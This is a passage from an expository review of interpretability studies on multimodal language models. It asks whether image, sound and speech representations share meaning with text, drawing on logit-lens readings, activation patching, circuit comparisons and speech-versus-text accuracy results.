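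The subtraction affects what the result means. In the toy model, suppose that a grey image has the state (1, 1, 6) and the average word has (1, 1, −1). Subtracting the first from the cat patch and the second from the written "cat" leaves (1, 0, 0) in both cases, which raises their cosine similarity from −0.06 to 1. Images and text can therefore differ by a large constant offset and still represent what distinguishes a cat from other things in the same way. Whether that offset matters depends on the later layers.

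### Writing a word into a picture or a sound

Wu and colleagues tested whether Chameleon uses meanings shared between text and images by changing its hidden states. They gave it images containing two colours and, from a given layer onward, replaced the states at one colour's patches with the unembedding vector for a new colour minus the vector for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. At the best layers, it named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. The untouched colour serves as a control, because a vector that just made the model say "blue" would also have disrupted its answer about that colour.

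This shows that the later layers can use a written word's vector at an image position, but a real blue patch may not carry that vector, and Chameleon's patches seldom decode to the right word. The replacement also removed everything else at those positions in every later layer, so the model had no competing visual information there.

The experiment on sound is more informative because the inserted word isn't the answer. SALMONN processed 1,000 animal sounds and had to answer whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, Wu and colleagues added the unembedding vector for another animal and subtracted the vector for the real one (for example, "duck" minus "dog"). The model became less likely to answer "yes" when they replaced a mammal's vector with a non-mammal's, and more likely when they did the reverse. General damage to the model would not push the answers in opposite directions.

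To get from "duck" to "no", the model has to use information about ducks, which it probably learned from text. Of these results, this is the best evidence of shared use. It has the same weakness as Jiang and colleagues' edits to image states, because the effect grew with the size of the added vector, and a large addition may be much stronger than anything a real sound produces. Repeating the test with an addition no larger than real duck sounds' component along the "duck" direction would show whether the effect occurs at realistic strengths.

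### Separate circuits for the same task

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for shared use without inserting words. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks, each in both written and picture form. In the counting task, for example, the model counts the bananas in a list of words or in an image. The other tasks cover arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

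For each version of a task, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance on it. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of every component outside it with those from a prompt with a different answer. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, the circuits for the written and picture versions shared only 18% of their components.

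They then divided each circuit by position and swapped one part at a time between the two versions.

| Positions | Overlap between circuits | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | almost none | no better than random components |
| The question | 12% | little loss |
| The start of the answer | 38% | little loss |

The model therefore uses different components to process a picture of bananas at the image positions than to process the written word "banana". Once the information has moved to the text positions, the components that handle the question and produce the answer are largely interchangeable between the two inputs.

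The low overlap is weaker evidence of separate processing than the failed swaps are, because models contain redundant components. The results at the question and answer positions show that different components can do the same job. Comparing the circuits for two written wordings of each task would show how much overlap to expect without an image.

### Giving early layers the late image states

Nikankin and colleagues also measured, at each layer, how closely each image position resembled its best match in the written version. The similarity rose slowly, and in two of the three models it became high only after the later positions had received most of the information they use. If the image states become text-like too late to be useful, making those states available in earlier layers might improve the model's performance.

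They tested this with back-patching. They ran the prompt once and recorded the states at the image positions in a later layer. They then reran the prompt, replaced the states at those positions in an earlier layer with the recorded ones, and let the model continue. For counting in Gemma-3-12B, copying states from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, it rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points. These gains are consistent with the idea that a model can use an image better when its representation of the image resembles that of text.

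Several details make the gains less convincing. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and kept the best for each model and task, which favours results that are high by chance. The average also includes a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on the mood task, and the other 14 results average about 3.7. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the best source on two tasks was layer 11 of 28, which is not a late layer.

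Back-patching also gives the image states extra processing, which could help whether or not they become more like text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the written prompts and found smaller gains than for the image states in about 79% of cases. But the models already scored above 97% on the written version in five of the 15 combinations of model and task, leaving little room for improvement. On facts about people and landmarks, where a shared representation of a person should have been especially useful, the gains were small (0.3 to 2.4 points), and for two of the models the control did better in over half the cases.

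A better control would keep the depth of the copied states the same but vary how much they resemble text. For example, researchers could remove from the copied states only the part that lies along the matching text states. If the gain remained, the extra processing would be a more likely cause than the resemblance to text.

The late rise in similarity and the alignment at layer 1 in Gemma 3 4B can both be real, because the two studies measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues compare states directly with text from the same layer, while Wybitul and colleagues first subtract the averages, which removes any constant offset. The studies also use different models. Among those Nikankin and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-12B, a larger relative of Gemma 3 4B, was the one with high similarity through most of its layers.

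### A Chinese word for an English recording

The lens often returns words in a language that appears in neither the recording nor the prompt, such as Chinese in Qwen3-Omni. The hidden state may represent a concept that belongs to no particular language. Alternatively, the word's language may only reflect which unembedding vectors are closest to the hidden state.

The word the lens returns doesn't show whether the state contains anything specific to English. For example, if the state is (2, 1), an unembedding vector of (0.9, 0.3) for "bird" gives a score of 2.1, and one of (0.8, 0.4) for the Chinese word gives 2.0. The lens returns "bird", although the state favours English only slightly.

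Written language provides better evidence. Llama-3 was trained mostly on English. When it processes Chinese text, the lens gives the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese-language model, whose middle layers favour Chinese when it processes English text. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, and its middle layers do not clearly favour any of them. The closest tokens in those layers are mostly symbols without an obvious meaning, but BLOOM still represents a sentence and its translation more similarly than two unrelated sentences.

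BLOOM is the most useful case because its representations of text in different languages are close together even though they don't decode into readable words. The English words decoded from Llama-3 may therefore be labels that the unembedding matrix attaches to a shared representation.

Wu and colleagues also found evidence that Llama-3 uses shared representations across languages. They took the difference between its middle-layer states for "good" and "bad" and added it to the model's hidden states while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. Vectors from the English words shifted the mood of the continuation about as well as vectors from their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. This is hard to explain if the English readings come only from the position of the unembedding vectors.

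For written text, the two interpretations are compatible. The middle layers hold something that several languages share, and the unembedding matrix determines which language's word the lens returns. Bayazit and colleagues found less English with a different method than with the logit lens, which is consistent with this account.

The evidence is weaker for images and sounds. The Chinese word for "bird" appears more often with birdsong, but both interpretations predict that. A state that represents the concept of a bird should give high scores to both the English and Chinese words at the same positions. If the English word ranks no higher than unrelated English words wherever the Chinese one ranks first, the reading reflects the Chinese vocabulary more than a shared concept. Published counts of the top word's language don't show how the English word ranks at those positions.

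### Speech: the right words and the wrong answer

A spoken word can decode correctly even if speech and text don't share meanings in the model. A speech recogniser, for example, can turn the sound of "capital" into its spelling without representing what a capital city is. In the interleaved models, the early reading of "Pakistan" as "pack" fits the sound but not the meaning. A decoded transcript therefore shows mainly that the model has recovered the wording.

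Decoding "London" from speech is better evidence of shared meaning when the speaker has said only "the capital of the United Kingdom" than when the speaker has said "London". Decoding "lion" from a roar is also better evidence, because the audio doesn't contain the word. Homophones such as "flour" and "flower" would provide a direct test. If a speech state resembled the written word "flour" in a sentence about baking and "flower" in a sentence about gardens, the word's sound alone couldn't explain the difference.

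A model's representations of speech and text can be far apart even when the wording is identical. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) compared representations of sentences across languages and modalities in SALMONN and Seamless, a translation model. A written sentence was usually closer to its nearest written translation than to the same sentence spoken aloud. In SONAR, whose developers trained it to bring languages and modalities together, the spoken version was closer for most languages.

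Models also reason less well from speech. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same questions in writing and as synthetic speech, and all four were less accurate on speech. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a spoken version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on four kinds of reasoning puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). For the last column, a speech recogniser transcribed the recording and the model read the transcript.

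| Questions | Written | Spoken | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMMLU | 73.5% | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| BBH | 72.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |

Most of the gap on BBH comes from puzzles about a chain of people who lie or tell the truth. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of these when they were written and 52.0% when they were spoken, little better than guessing between two answers. Navigation puzzles showed no gap (58.0% for both). The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the recordings with an error rate under 5%, which suggests that they were clear. The model may therefore recover the words and still fail to reason with them, but Hsu and colleagues didn't check whether the words were decodable at the speech positions in the failed puzzles.

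They compared the hidden states using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether positions that resemble each other in the spoken version also resemble each other in the written one. Speech and text scored high in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. But CKA ignores any rotation of a whole set of states, so two sets at right angles to each other could still get the maximum score of 1. The high scores therefore show that speech and text states share a pattern, but not that they are close to each other.

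To track the answer across layers, they applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and measured the margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. On the 233 puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only in writing, the written version had the larger margin in layers 23 to 28, by 0.135 on average. On the 107 that it solved only in speech, the spoken version had the larger margin, by 0.230.

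Some difference was inevitable, because the groups were defined by which version the model answered correctly, and the margin in the last layers largely determines the answer. It is more interesting that the two versions separate late, after the middle layers where CKA is high. But the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, so it could have missed an earlier separation.

Qwen2-Audio has no clear band of high similarity in its middle layers, although Ògúnrèmí and colleagues found recognisable words in the output of its connector. This resembles the toy example, in that there is some pointing but little sign of a pattern shared with text.

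*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that Hsu and colleagues, in an earlier version of the paper titled *Anatomy of the Modality Gap*, attributed the gap to the length of speech sequences and how sparsely they carry meaning. Hsu and colleagues are more cautious in the current version. In the last six layers, the position where the answer begins typically spreads most of its attention over 3.7 times as many speech tokens as text tokens. Concentrating this attention made the model favour one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 61 of 178 puzzles that the model had solved only in writing, but overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the change must also have made many correct answers wrong.

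Bringing speech states closer to text can raise or lower accuracy. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that the gap shrinks as speech and text representations become more similar, and that improving the match between individual speech and text tokens can raise accuracy. In an exploratory test, Hsu and colleagues instead shifted and rescaled the speech states to have the same average and spread as text. Doing this at the input layer reduced accuracy on BBH from 62.3% to 46.8%. The two results are compatible if the model benefits when each stretch of speech resembles the right word but relies on the overall offset between speech and text to process speech correctly.
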